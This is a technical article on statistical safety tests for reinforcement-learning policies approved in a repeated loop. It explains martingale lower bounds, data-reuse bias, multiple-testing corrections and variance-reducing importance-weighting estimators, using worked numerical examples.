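# Martingale bounds for safety tests on data collected by previously approved policies

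## The approval loop and the data it leaves behind

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data that other rules collected. It matters when trying out a new rule is costly or dangerous. For example, a hospital that wants to change how it assigns treatments, or a company about to replace the program that chooses its advertisements, would like evidence about the new rule before using it on patients or customers. A safety test uses the existing data to compute a lower confidence bound, a value that the new rule's true performance is at or above with high probability. It approves the rule only if this bound is at or above a set threshold.

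Much of the theory behind these tests assumes that the samples are independent, which is reasonable for a single test on data from one unchanging rule. But systems in use change repeatedly, and each new test runs on data collected by rules that earlier tests approved. Because earlier results determine which rule collects later data, the samples depend on one another, and an error bound that assumes independence can be wrong without any sign of this in the data. Martingale theory, a branch of probability, provides bounds that require only that each new error term average out to zero given everything that came before it, so the samples need not be independent.

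Repeated updating is now routine, including in regulated fields. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate later modifications. They also point out that every update changes the risk of later ones, because the newly deployed version becomes the benchmark for the next.

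### How the loop runs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might prescribe drug A with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1 to patients over sixty. An episode is one run of decisions, such as one patient's course of treatment, and its trajectory is the full record of situations, actions and rewards. The return is a single number, calculated from the trajectory, that measures how well the episode went. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, a convention that most of the bounds in this field rely on. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over infinitely many episodes.

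With these terms the loop has five steps.

1. Run an approved policy for a batch of episodes. It is the behavior policy for that batch.
2. Log the situations, the actions, the probability with which the behavior policy chose each action, and the return.
3. Propose a candidate policy.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from logged data, and compare it with the threshold.
5. If the bound reaches the threshold, approve the candidate, which can then serve as the next behavior policy. Otherwise keep the old one. Go back to step 1.

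*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents the loop as an algorithm, Daedalus, which keeps a list of approved policies and always runs the one it predicts will perform best. The user chooses a performance threshold and delta, the allowed probability that one safety test approves a policy whose value is below that threshold. The paper sets the threshold to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, which suits an operator who has a working system and is reluctant to let an algorithm change it. Its experiments use a delta of 0.05. Because delta applies to each test separately, the probability of at least one wrong approval in two such tests can be as high as 0.10.

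Thomas and colleagues use "safe" to describe what the observed data support, not the policy itself, so an excellent policy can fail the test if there is too little data. The threshold matters as much as the bound. If it stays at the level of the initial policy, a third policy that is worse than the second can still pass as long as it beats the first. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter notion, in which any update that lowers the value relative to the policy it replaces is unsafe, and they limit the expected number of such updates.

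For step 2, it is enough to log the probability of the action actually chosen, as *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) assumes. Storing every version of the policy would be cumbersome, since production policies can be large neural networks that change many times a day. If the policy never changed, an analyst could estimate the action probabilities afterwards from the whole dataset. But when it changes at every step, the probability has to be logged, because each version leaves only one observation and cannot be reconstructed from it.

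### A running example

In the smallest case that still shows the difficulty, each episode consists of one decision between a "new" action, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and the "usual" action, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Success gives a return of 1 and failure a return of 0. The situation is the same in every episode, so a policy is a single number $p$, the probability of taking "new", and its value is $0.9p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 + 0.2p$.

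The first policy takes "new" with probability 0.1 and has value 0.72, which is also the threshold. It runs for 1,000 episodes, and a safety test on those episodes then decides whether to approve a second policy, which takes "new" with probability 0.5. If the test approves it, the second policy runs for another 1,000 episodes; otherwise, the first policy continues. The policy of interest is a candidate that takes "new" with probability 0.6 and has value 0.82. Delta is 0.05. The operator does not know the success chances, which are stated here so that every method can be checked against the truth.

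Neither batch directly measures how the candidate would do, because both behavior policies take "new" less often than the candidate would. The importance weight corrects for this by dividing the probability of the observed action under the candidate by its probability under the behavior policy. In the first batch, the behavior policy took "new" in about 100 of 1,000 episodes. The candidate would have taken it in about 600, so each "new" episode counts six times. The behavior policy took "usual" in about 900 episodes and the candidate would have taken it in about 400, so each "usual" episode counts 0.44 times.

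| Policy | Chance of "new" | Value | Candidate's weight on "new" | Candidate's weight on "usual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (batch one) | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Second (batch two, if approved) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Candidate | 0.6 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted return is the return multiplied by its weight, and it is the basic quantity in everything that follows. For episodes with several decisions, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines the weight as the product of the ratios for the individual decisions. Two "new" actions in a row under the first policy would have a weight of 36.

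### The mean survives, independence does not

Whether data from several behavior policies are independent depends on how the policies were chosen. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two cases in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*. If all the policies are fixed before collection starts, the trajectories are independent, although they do not all have the same distribution. If each policy may depend on all the earlier trajectories, the trajectories are dependent. The approval loop is an example of the second case because the data already collected help determine which policies are approved to collect more.

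In the example, if the first test fails, the first policy also runs in batch two, and a weighted return there is 6 with probability 0.09, 0.44 with probability 0.63, and 0 with probability 0.28. If the test passes, a weighted return in batch two is 1.2 with probability 0.45, 0.8 with probability 0.35, and 0 with probability 0.20. A 6 in batch two can therefore occur only if the test failed. Because the test result depends on the returns in batch one, the returns in the two batches are dependent.

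Now compare the means. If the test failed, the mean weighted return in batch two is

$$0.09 \times 6 + 0.63 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82,$$

and if it passed, the mean is

$$0.45 \times 1.2 + 0.35 \times 0.8 = 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82.$$

Both equal the candidate's value. The approval changed the whole shape of the distribution and left its centre where it was.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers, but the general argument needs three more terms. The history $H_{t-1}$ is everything observed before episode $t$, including test results and approvals. A conditional expectation given the history is the average over the ways the next episode could go, with the history held fixed. Just before episode 1,001, for instance, the conditional expectation of the next unweighted return is 0.72 if the test failed and 0.80 if it passed. A quantity is predictable if the history fixes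 it before the next observation arrives. The policy that will run in episode 1,001 is unknown at the outset, but it is predictable because it is settled by the time that episode starts. A behavior policy may change after every episode, by any procedure, and still be predictable, provided the procedure uses only the past.

Write $\pi$ for the candidate, $b_t$ for the behavior policy in episode $t$, and $X_t$, $A_t$ and $R_t$ for the situation, the action and the return. The weight is $W_t = \pi(A_t \mid X_t)/b_t(A_t \mid X_t)$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$, and $r(x,a)$ the expected return after action $a$ in that situation. Then

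$$\mathbb{E}[W_t R_t \mid H_{t-1}] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a b_t(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{b_t(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a) = v,$$

where $v$ is the candidate's value. The behavior policy generates each action with probability $b_t$, the weight divides by the same $b_t$, and the two cancel. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, prove the same identity for general situations and actions, and build their bounds on it. Zhan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a more elaborate score, which adds a model of the outcomes fitted to earlier observations only.

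Subtracting the value $v$ gives the error term $D_t = W_t R_t - v$, which satisfies $\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid H_{t-1}] = 0$. Such a term is a martingale difference, and the running total of these terms is a martingale. The gains of a gambler who bets on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss have the same structure. Each stake depends on earlier results, so the gains are not independent, but each bet has an expected gain of zero when the gambler places it.

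Two useful facts follow at once. If the operator fixes the total of 2,000 episodes in advance, the average weighted return has expectation exactly 0.82, whatever the first test decides. And the errors of different episodes are uncorrelated. For $s < t$ the earlier error $D_s$ is already part of the history, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D_s D_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_s\,\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid H_{t-1}]\big] = 0,$$

and the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, just as for independent data. Uncorrelated is still a weaker property than independent. How widely the terms in batch two scatter depends on the approval, which is why a bound has to do more than add up variances.

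The next error has mean zero given the past, but a past error need not have mean zero given what happens later. Approval is more likely when batch one happened to go well, so in runs where the second policy was approved, the weighted returns of batch one will tend to average more than 0.82. An auditor who looks only at successful updates therefore sees a sample that is biased upward. An operator who deletes episodes after seeing their returns introduces the same kind of selection bias, because whether an episode counts is then no longer predictable.

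The derivation also requires two conditions. The first is coverage: the behavior policy must give some probability to every action that the candidate might take. Had the first policy never taken "new", the weight on "usual" would be 0.4 and the weighted returns would average 0.28, far below 0.82. Thomas shows that when returns cannot be negative, missing coverage can only lower the expected estimate. With a lower bound, it can therefore make good candidates fail, but it does not make bad ones pass. Coverage rules out behavior policies whose action is fully determined by the past, as in the "upper confidence bound" family of learning algorithms. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, is acceptable if one can compute its probabilities.

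In the running example, coverage improves because the second policy resembles the candidate more than the first does. In real loops, coverage often gets worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that overlap between the target policy and the data-collection policy often deteriorates during collection. Learning algorithms gradually stop trying actions that did poorly early on, which leaves little data for evaluating a candidate that would use those actions. The mean of the candidate's weighted returns remains correct, but most of it comes from rare episodes with very large weights.

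The second condition is that the candidate does not depend on the returns used to judge it, because $\pi$ is a constant in the calculation. In the running example, this holds if the operator wrote the candidate down before the first episode. It fails if the operator picked the candidate because it scored well on batch one, and step 3 of the loop tends to lead to roughly this kind of choice.

### The environment must not react to past actions

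The derivation used the same $P(x)$ and $r(x,a)$ in every episode, whatever the history. Waudby-Smith and colleagues state precisely how much of this is necessary. The distribution of the next situation, and the distribution of the return given the situation and action, may depend on earlier situations but not on earlier actions or returns. Seasonal drift in who visits a clinic is therefore allowed, but the candidate then has a different value $v_t$ in each episode, and the weighted returns give information about the average of those values. A test of one fixed value, as in the running example, also requires $v_t$ to stay constant.

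The restriction is that actions in one episode must not change the conditions under which the next episode starts. Within an episode, actions may change later situations in any way, because the product of ratios covers the whole sequence.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the failure with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return for both. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will recommend running every day, because running is better on any given day, and this will make the damage worse. If the data come mostly from running, even the logged performance of walking declines, at a rate a robot that only walked would never experience.

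In the running example, suppose that heavy use of "new" by the second policy lowers both success chances by 0.1 throughout batch two, to 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted returns in that batch now average $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, and the average over both batches is 0.77. This is neither the candidate's value in the original environment nor what the candidate would have earned if it had run from the start. The candidate takes "new" more often than either behavior policy, so it would have caused more wear, sooner. The importance weight adjusts for the action taken in the current episode, but not for the earlier actions that changed the conditions at its start.

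Waudby-Smith and colleagues observe that their intervals still cover a well-defined quantity in such a case, the average of the candidate's expected returns given the history that actually occurred. This makes the problem harder to notice, because that average no longer measures how the candidate would have done if it had been the policy in use, which is what a safety test needs to measure. Careful randomization and logging do not fix this. In a vaccine trial, to use their example, one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome however well the trial assigns the doses.

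Whether the condition holds is thus a judgement about the application, and often an uncomfortable one. Thomas mentions robots that have worn down since the data were collected and bacteria that have since become resistant to a treatment. Chandak and colleagues add recommendation systems, whose users' tastes shift in response to earlier recommendations. The running example allows a partial check, because the success rate of "usual" should be about 0.7 in both batches. A clear drop would show that something had changed, but not whether the policy caused it.

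Zhou and colleagues make the stronger assumption that deployment decisions do not affect the process that generates training data for later candidates, so their setting excludes the feedback from approvals to data that defines the loop. Chandak and colleagues allow the environment to react, but assume that the pattern of change is stable and use it to forecast the candidate's future performance. *StreamLTT* (2026) covers prediction systems on a stream of cases whose distribution may depend on earlier outcomes, and replaces the fixed population risk with a risk defined for the stream. It still requires the operator to fix, before certification begins, a finite family of policies to test.

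## Choosing which earlier data may count for a candidate policy

In an approval loop, the operator usually finds the candidate by searching logged data, so they must check whether each logged episode can still be used to test it. An episode may count toward a candidate's bound if the operator fixed the candidate before the episode began, or chose the candidate by a process that the episode could not influence.

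For a candidate fixed earlier, this follows from the derivation already given. Suppose a search produces the candidate $\hat\pi$ from everything observed up to the end of episode $s$. For every later episode $t$, the history already contains the candidate, so

$$\mathbb{E}[W_t R_t \mid H_{t-1}] = v(\hat\pi), \qquad t > s.$$

The value on the right is random because a different history would have led to a different candidate. But it is fixed before episode $s+1$ starts, which is all the martingale argument requires.

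The rule also covers data held back from the search. Suppose one policy runs for 1,000 episodes, and the operator sets 800 aside and picks a candidate using only the other 200. Because the policy never changed, the episodes are independent, so knowing the candidate reveals nothing about the 800 held back. Their weighted returns still equal the candidate's value on average.

A random split of this kind keeps the locked episodes from influencing the candidate only if the behavior policy did not depend on them during data collection. If the policy updates after every episode, the return in a locked episode affects the actions in later training episodes, and through them the candidate. Splitting by time avoids this, because the candidate is chosen using the earlier episodes and tested on the later ones.

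### How a single episode can double the estimate

The smallest example of a violation has one episode and two actions, A and B. The behavior policy picks each with probability 0.5, and each succeeds half the time, so every policy has a value of 0.5. If the action taken in the episode succeeds, the operator then proposes a candidate that always takes that action. If it fails, the operator proposes a candidate that always takes the other one.

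If A succeeded, the candidate is "always A", the weight is 1/0.5 = 2, and the weighted return is 2. If A failed, the candidate is "always B", and both the weight and the return are 0. The same holds with the letters exchanged. Half of all episodes succeed, so the weighted return averages

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.0,$$

twice the true value. Had the operator written down "always A" beforehand, the weighted return would be 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5 as it should. The weights are correct in both cases. What went wrong is that the candidate gives a high weight to the episode exactly when its return was high.

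More data helps only if the search is restricted. With $n$ episodes and a choice between "always A" and "always B", picking whichever looks better gives an average estimate of about $0.5 + 0.56/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.556 for 100 episodes and 0.518 for 1,000. But if the log identifies each patient uniquely, a candidate can apply the repeat-or-switch rule patient by patient, repeating the logged action where it succeeded and switching where it failed. Every logged success then gets a weight of 2 and every failure a weight of 0, so the estimate averages 1.0 whether there is one episode or ten thousand.

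Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, call this error target bias and prove that it can arise with only two trajectories. They study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along an estimated gradient. The first policy generates a trajectory, an update based on that trajectory produces the second policy, and the second policy generates another trajectory. If both trajectories then serve to evaluate the second policy, the later one contributes an unbiased term, because the policy existed before it. The earlier one may not, since the second policy carries information about the trajectory that shaped it. For a target chosen independently of the history, both terms are unbiased. The proof concerns gradients, but it uses only the probabilities of the trajectories and works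 equally well with returns. (The paper separates target bias from cross-time bias, which comes from the weights.)

### The path around a training and test split

The standard precaution is to use one part of the data to search for a candidate policy and another to test it. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. Their search uses only the training set. It returns a single candidate because testing more would increase the risk of a wrong approval.

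The search also uses the training set to predict whether a candidate will pass a test of the planned size. With few trajectories, it tends to overfit and propose a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. This wastes data but does not make the test less safe. Limiting how far a candidate may move from the initial policy reduced the waste. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated control task, this limit cut the number of trajectories needed for an improvement under the paper's most conservative bound from 900 to 400.

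For a single update, the split is a complete cure. In a loop it leaves a path open:

1. The first policy gathers batch one, which the operator divides into training and test episodes.
2. The training episodes determine the first candidate.
3. The test episodes determine whether that candidate passes, and therefore which policy gathers batch two.
4. The training episodes from both batches determine the second candidate.
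5. The test episodes from both batches decide whether the second candidate passes.

The test episodes from batch one now help to judge a candidate that they helped to choose. Nobody searched them directly, but they influenced the approval, which changed the new training data and, in turn, the candidate.

The running example gives a sense of the size. Treat all 1,000 episodes of batch one as test episodes, and suppose that the safety test approves the second policy when its average weighted return is at least 0.79, a margin of 0.07 above the threshold. By a normal approximation, this happens in about 59% of runs. The candidate's weighted returns in batch one, whose mean over all runs is 0.82, then average about 0.854 in the approved runs and 0.771 in the others. If the operator wrote this candidate down at the start and tests it in every run, the two errors cancel:

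$$0.593 \times 0.854 + 0.407 \times 0.771 \approx 0.82.$$

If the search proposes this candidate only after an approval, batch one counts for it only in the runs where that batch's results were favorable by chance, so the estimate from batch one is about 0.03 too high on average.

Daedalus empties its test set whenever it approves a policy, so that episodes that influenced the approval are not used to test candidates that depend on it. After a failed test, it keeps the test episodes and reuses them. This does not create the same dependence, because as long as tests fail, the test set has no effect on which policy runs. The new training data and the candidates drawn from them are therefore the same as if the test set had never been used.

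The paper also describes Daedalus2, a variant that never empties the test set, which Thomas and colleagues recommend. They acknowledge that its weighted returns are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and compare the procedure to using the same data to form a hypothesis and then to test it. They accept this because the test set grows with every round, and because they expect their bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh any bias. The problem does not arise before the first change of policy, because the initial policy collected all the data up to that point.

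In his dissertation, Thomas adds that the dependence passes through a single yes-or-no value per test. (The printed sentence refers to the training set, but the argument requires the test set.) But Daedalus2 also uses the test episodes to rank the approved policies when choosing which one runs next, so some information also passes through the ranking.

### A ceiling on the leak

Neither text calculates how much harm one yes-or-no value per test can do. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) uses a counting argument to find a worst case. The team, which includes US Food and Drug Administration researchers, considers a developer who tests a series of software updates on one fixed dataset and learns only whether each update passed.

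There is one possible first update, two possible second updates (one for each result of the first test), four possible third updates, and so on. Over $T$ tests, these form a tree of $2^T - 1$ possible updates, and the developer follows one path through it. Once the pattern of results is given, the test data have no further influence on the update, so an analyst can treat the whole tree as fixed in advance. Testing each update at level $\delta/(2^T-1)$ keeps the total probability of any wrong approval at or below $\delta$.

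Feng and colleagues assume independent test observations, but the counting step also works for an approval loop, provided that the test episodes affect the loop only through pass or fail. Within each pattern of results, the test episodes don't influence the candidate, so an ordinary martingale bound applies. If every test runs at level $\delta$ on reused data, the second test therefore wrongly approves a policy with probability at most $2\delta$, the third with at most $4\delta$, and the sixth with at most $32\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the last bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee. Reuse may raise the error probability far less than these bounds allow, but that claim rests on judgement about the application. The bounds are also too low for a team that sees more than pass or fail, since a report that gives the estimate to three decimals provides much more information for the next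 search.

Even without any leak, the risk of a wrong approval accumulates over tests. The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the separate errors, limits the probability of at least one wrong approval over $k$ iterations to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$. The published paper gives $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$, but the 2 is almost certainly a misprint, since the dissertation from the same year has $k\delta$. Three independent tests that each err with probability 0.05 produce at least one error with probability $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.143$, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.10. For ten tests at 0.05, the printed formula still gives 0.10, while the correct bound is 0.50.

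### What the experiments on reuse can show

Thomas and colleagues tested Daedalus2 on a four-by-four grid that an agent must cross, on Mountain Car, and on an advertising problem built from a Fortune 20 company's data. On the grid and in the advertising problem, the algorithm never approved a policy that performed below the threshold. In Mountain Car, it did so at a rate below 0.6%, while the allowed rate was 5%.

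Daedalus2 was safe in these three domains, but we can infer little from this about the size of the leak, because the paper's exact bound is very conservative. In a simulation with independent samples from a skewed distribution, chosen to resemble weighted returns, the bound was supposed to fail in at most 5% of trials, and it never failed in 100,000. A leak could multiply an error rate this low several times without producing a visible error.

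The bound's conservatism cannot fully explain the low error rates. The experiments also used two approximate bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap. The bootstrap erred about 5% of the time in the same simulation, but it also stayed below 0.6% in Mountain Car. Most candidates were probably good, since the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement, and the test can only make a wrong approval when the search proposes a bad candidate.

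The number of trials also limits what the experiments show. The learning curves average 100 trials each for the grid and Mountain Car, and ten for advertising. If the advertising error rate comes from the same ten trials, and each counts as one observation, zero errors is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The experiments also did not include the original Daedalus for comparison. A more informative experiment would run both versions on a problem where every candidate is slightly worse than the threshold, using a bound whose error rate on fresh data is known to be close to delta. Any excess errors in Daedalus2 would then be due to data reuse.

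Five years later, some of the same researchers knowingly made the same choice. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, a method for environments that drift over time. SPIN approves a candidate only if a lower bound on the candidate's forecast performance exceeds an upper bound on the existing safe policy's. The researchers write that each test should ideally use data that no earlier test has used, but they reuse test data to get tighter intervals. They argue that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stable environment.

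The results support that comparison. In a simulated recommender system with drift, a method that ignored the drift made the system worse in 12% to 20% of cases, while SPIN with an even split of the data did so in 5% to 7%. Both methods reused test data. Without drift, neither made the system worse in any case.

The zero without drift is more relevant to the leak, because drift cannot have contributed to it. It is somewhat reassuring but not surprising, because requiring two intervals not to overlap is a demanding criterion. With drift, SPIN slightly exceeded the allowed 5%, and the cause could be the forecasting model, the approximate intervals or the reuse of data. The published ablation varies the split between training and test data, the search objective and whether there is a safety test. It cannot separate these causes, because no version uses fresh data for every test.

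### Fresh data, named candidates or a uniform bound

Fresh data is the simplest remedy and the easiest to audit. The operator records when the candidate became final and counts only later episodes. An auditor can check this by comparing two timestamps, without knowing how the search worked or who looked at which results. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of work at Adobe, restates the related rule that test data may be used for only one safety test. Its advertising study kept a separate validation set for choosing among versions during training. No user appeared in more than one set, because two visits by one person are related and splitting them between training and test would leak information about the test data into training.

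Excluding earlier data discards evidence, and how much this matters depends heavily on which policy gathered each batch. In the running example, suppose the search settled on the candidate after batch one, so that only batch two may count. If the second policy gathered batch two, excluding batch one loses no precision compared with a plain average over both batches. A weighted return has variance 2.69 in batch one and 0.20 in batch two, because the second policy acts much more like the candidate. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, is 0.014 for batch two alone. It would be 0.027 for the plain average, even if batch one were free of bias. If the first policy gathered both batches, excluding batch one raises the standard error from 0.037 to 0.052.

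Naming candidates in advance lets all the data count. If the operator writes down $k$ candidates before collection starts and tests each at level $\delta/k$, the probability of approving any bad one is at most $\delta$, whatever the loop does in between. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this with a single split of independent data. The method builds five candidates on the training half that differ in how readily they fall back on the existing policy when the evidence is weak, tests each on the other half at a fifth of the allowed error, and deploys the first to pass. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of wrong approvals stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more samples, the method found improvements more often than the 2015 tests did.

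The correction for testing several candidates has to match the guarantee being made. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also tests several candidates on one test set, but controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those approved. An operator who approves twenty policies at a rate of 5% should expect about one of them to be bad. This guarantee may be acceptable for a company that wants varied data, but it is weaker than a limit on the probability of approving any bad policy.

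The main drawback of naming candidates in advance is that the operator can't choose them using what was learned during the loop. The tree correction allows this but makes the tests stricter, and Feng and colleagues show how to reduce the correction. When an update passes, its share of delta moves to the updates that would follow it. An operator who expects every update to pass can assign all of delta to the first test and transfer it after each approval. Each test then runs at the full level until one fails, after which no delta remains for further tests. The developer can also specify a hypothetical updating procedure beforehand, and the correction shrinks as the actual updates get closer to that procedure.

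A uniform bound is the most general option because it holds for every policy in a class at once, including whichever one the search picks. Leaks through approvals don't affect its validity, since it doesn't depend on how the candidate was chosen. The bound is looser for richer classes. In the patient-by-patient example, there are $2^n$ possible rules for $n$ patients, and dividing delta among them gives a bound that does not shrink as $n$ grows. It should not shrink, because the estimate in that example stays at 1.0 however large $n$ gets.

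For classes that are infinite but not too flexible, a measure of complexity replaces the number of policies in the bound. Sawarni and colleagues use the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can assign two treatments in every possible way. Their error scales with $\sqrt{(d\ln(n/d) + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for one fixed policy. Montenegro and colleagues deal with target bias in a similar way. They cover the region that the parameters can reach with a fine grid, apply Freedman's inequality (a martingale bound) at the grid points, and show that the error changes little between them. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A gradient bound has this dependence even for a fixed policy, because a gradient has one component per parameter, but a bound on a value, which is a single number,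 has it only because the bound must hold for all policies at once.

The table compares the remedies for a total allowed risk of 0.05. It assumes that a bound's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\text{level})/n}$ and takes one test at level 0.05 as the unit. The last row uses a VC dimension of 10 and 2,000 episodes and ignores constants, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

| Remedy | Episodes that may count | Level of each test | Data needed |
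|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates, fresh data for each | Those after the candidate was fixed | 0.005 | 1.8 units for every test |
| Ten candidates named in advance | All | 0.005 | 1.8 units, shared |
| Ten tests, candidates adapted to pass or fail only | All test episodes | 0.05 / 1,023 | 3.3 units, shared |
| Any candidate from a class | All | 0.05 for the whole class | About 19 units, shared |

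The tree correction needs less data than its 1,023 branches suggest, because the data requirement depends on the level only through a logarithm. For ten updates, it needs less than twice the data required for ten named candidates. It does require that only pass or fail is released, and that the test episodes are not used for any other decision, including which approved policy runs next.

For very simple classes, a bound that holds for every policy at once can be only a little wider than a bound for a single policy. In the running example, the value of any policy is $p$ times the value of "always new" plus $1-p$ times the value of "always usual". The operator can compute a lower bound for each of these two policies at level 0.025 and combine them with weights $p$ and $1-p$. With probability at least 0.95, the result is valid for every $p$ at once, including a $p$ chosen after looking at all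 the data. Halving the level widens each bound's margin by about 11%, and adding the two margins widens the result somewhat more. This method doesn't work for a neural network with a million parameters, and fresh data is usually the only practical choice for such a candidate.

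## Weighting returns when each behavior policy was chosen from earlier results

After determining which episodes may count for a candidate, the operator must convert each one into a number. The weighted return is the simplest choice, but its variance can be so large that almost no candidates pass the test. Statisticians have developed several alternatives with smaller variance, mostly for independent data.

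In an approval loop, an alternative estimator can be used in a martingale bound if its term for episode $t$ depends only on that episode and the history before it, and has conditional mean $v$, the candidate's value. For a lower bound, a conditional mean of at most $v$ is enough, because any bias then lowers the estimate. This section assumes that the operator fixed the candidate before the episodes began, so there is no target bias.

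### Products of weights over a trajectory

For an episode with $T$ decisions, the whole-trajectory weight is

$$W_t = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_{t,k} \mid X_{t,k})}{b_t(A_{t,k} \mid X_{t,k})}.$$

The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of $W_t$ and cancel, so the operator doesn't need to model them. The term $W_tR_t$ has conditional mean $v$ however long the episode is.

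The variance, however, depends on the mean squared weight, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the trajectories of the two policies, as Montenegro and colleagues note. In the running example, the mean squared weight for one decision is 3.78 under the first policy and 1.04 under the second. An episode of ten such decisions would raise these numbers to the tenth power, giving about 590,000 and 1.5.

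With ten decisions, the first policy typically takes "new" once, and such an episode has a weight of 0.004. The candidate takes "new" six or more times in 63% of its episodes, so those episodes account for 63% of the expected weight, but the first policy produces one only about once in 6,800 episodes. As a result, the estimate is unbiased but rarely close to the true value. Most batches of 1,000 contain none of these episodes, and the estimate is then usually far too low. When a batch does contain one, that episode has a weight of at least 1,820, and with a return near 1 it alone adds roughly 1.8 or more to the average.

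Per-decision weights help when the return is a sum of rewards $r_{t,1} + \dots + r_{t,T}$ received along the way. Each reward gets only the ratios up to its own decision:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left( \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(A_{t,j} \mid X_{t,j})}{b_t(A_{t,j} \mid X_{t,j})} \right) r_{t,k}.$$

Later actions cannot change a reward that has already arrived, and their ratios have conditional mean 1, so omitting those ratios from the reward's weight preserves both the mean and the martingale property. For two decisions under the first policy, with each success adding 0.5 to the return, this reduces the variance of a term from 11.3 to 4.7. The last reward is still weighted by the full product of ratios, so the variance does not fall for a task whose only reward comes at the end.

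### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces the weight $W_t$ with $\min\{c, W_t\}$ for some cap $c$. When returns cannot be negative, clipping never increases the weighted return $W_tR_t$, so the conditional mean of the clipped term is at most $v$. A lower bound therefore stays valid for any cap determined by the history before the episode. An upper bound requires clipping the weight in $W_t(1-R_t)$ instead, because clipping it in $W_tR_t$ can lower the mean and make the upper bound too small.

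Capping the weights reduces variance but also loses approvals. With a cap of 3 in the running example, the terms from batch one average 0.55 instead of 0.82, and a bound built on them would have little chance of reaching the threshold of 0.72. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) uses the cap $c = \sqrt{n d / \ln(1/\delta)}$, which grows with the number of samples $n$ and the mean squared weight $d$. For batch one this cap is 35, well above the largest weight of 6, so it clips nothing. With ten decisions per episode, the cap would be about 14,000 and the largest possible weight would be 60 million.

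An operator who tries several caps on the same data and keeps the highest bound is running several tests and has to divide delta among them.

### Adding a model of the returns

Doubly robust terms combine the weight with a model $m_t(x,a)$ that predicts the return of action $a$ in situation $x$. For episodes with one decision the term is

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid X_t)\, m_t(X_t,a) + W_t\big(R_t - m_t(X_t,A_t)\big).$$

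The first part is the model's prediction for the candidate. The second corrects it with the weighted prediction error. If the history fixes $m_t$, the expected correction is exactly the amount by which the model is wrong, and $\Gamma_t$ has conditional mean $v$ however bad the model is. (The name comes from problems with unknown action probabilities, where the estimate can survive an error in either the model or the probabilities. Here the probabilities are known and the model only reduces variance.)

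A very crude model can achieve most of the variance reduction. If it predicts 0.8 for both actions in the running example, the variance of a batch-one term drops from 2.69 to 0.40, compared with 0.36 for a perfect model. Most of the variance of the plain weighted return comes from random variation in how often the rare action with weight 6 occurs, and subtracting any reasonable constant from the return removes most of that.

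The model must be fitted to past episodes only. With independent data, analysts often use cross-fitting. They split the data, fit the model on one part, apply it to the other, and then swap. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, note that this relies on independence, and instead refit the model at every step using the history up to that point. A flexible model fitted to all the data at once could reproduce every logged return. The correction would then be zero in every episode, and the estimate would depend entirely on the model's predictions. Lee and Ma also show that the model's errors enter the mean squared error multiplied by the squared weight, so accuracy matters most for actions that the behavior policy rarely took.

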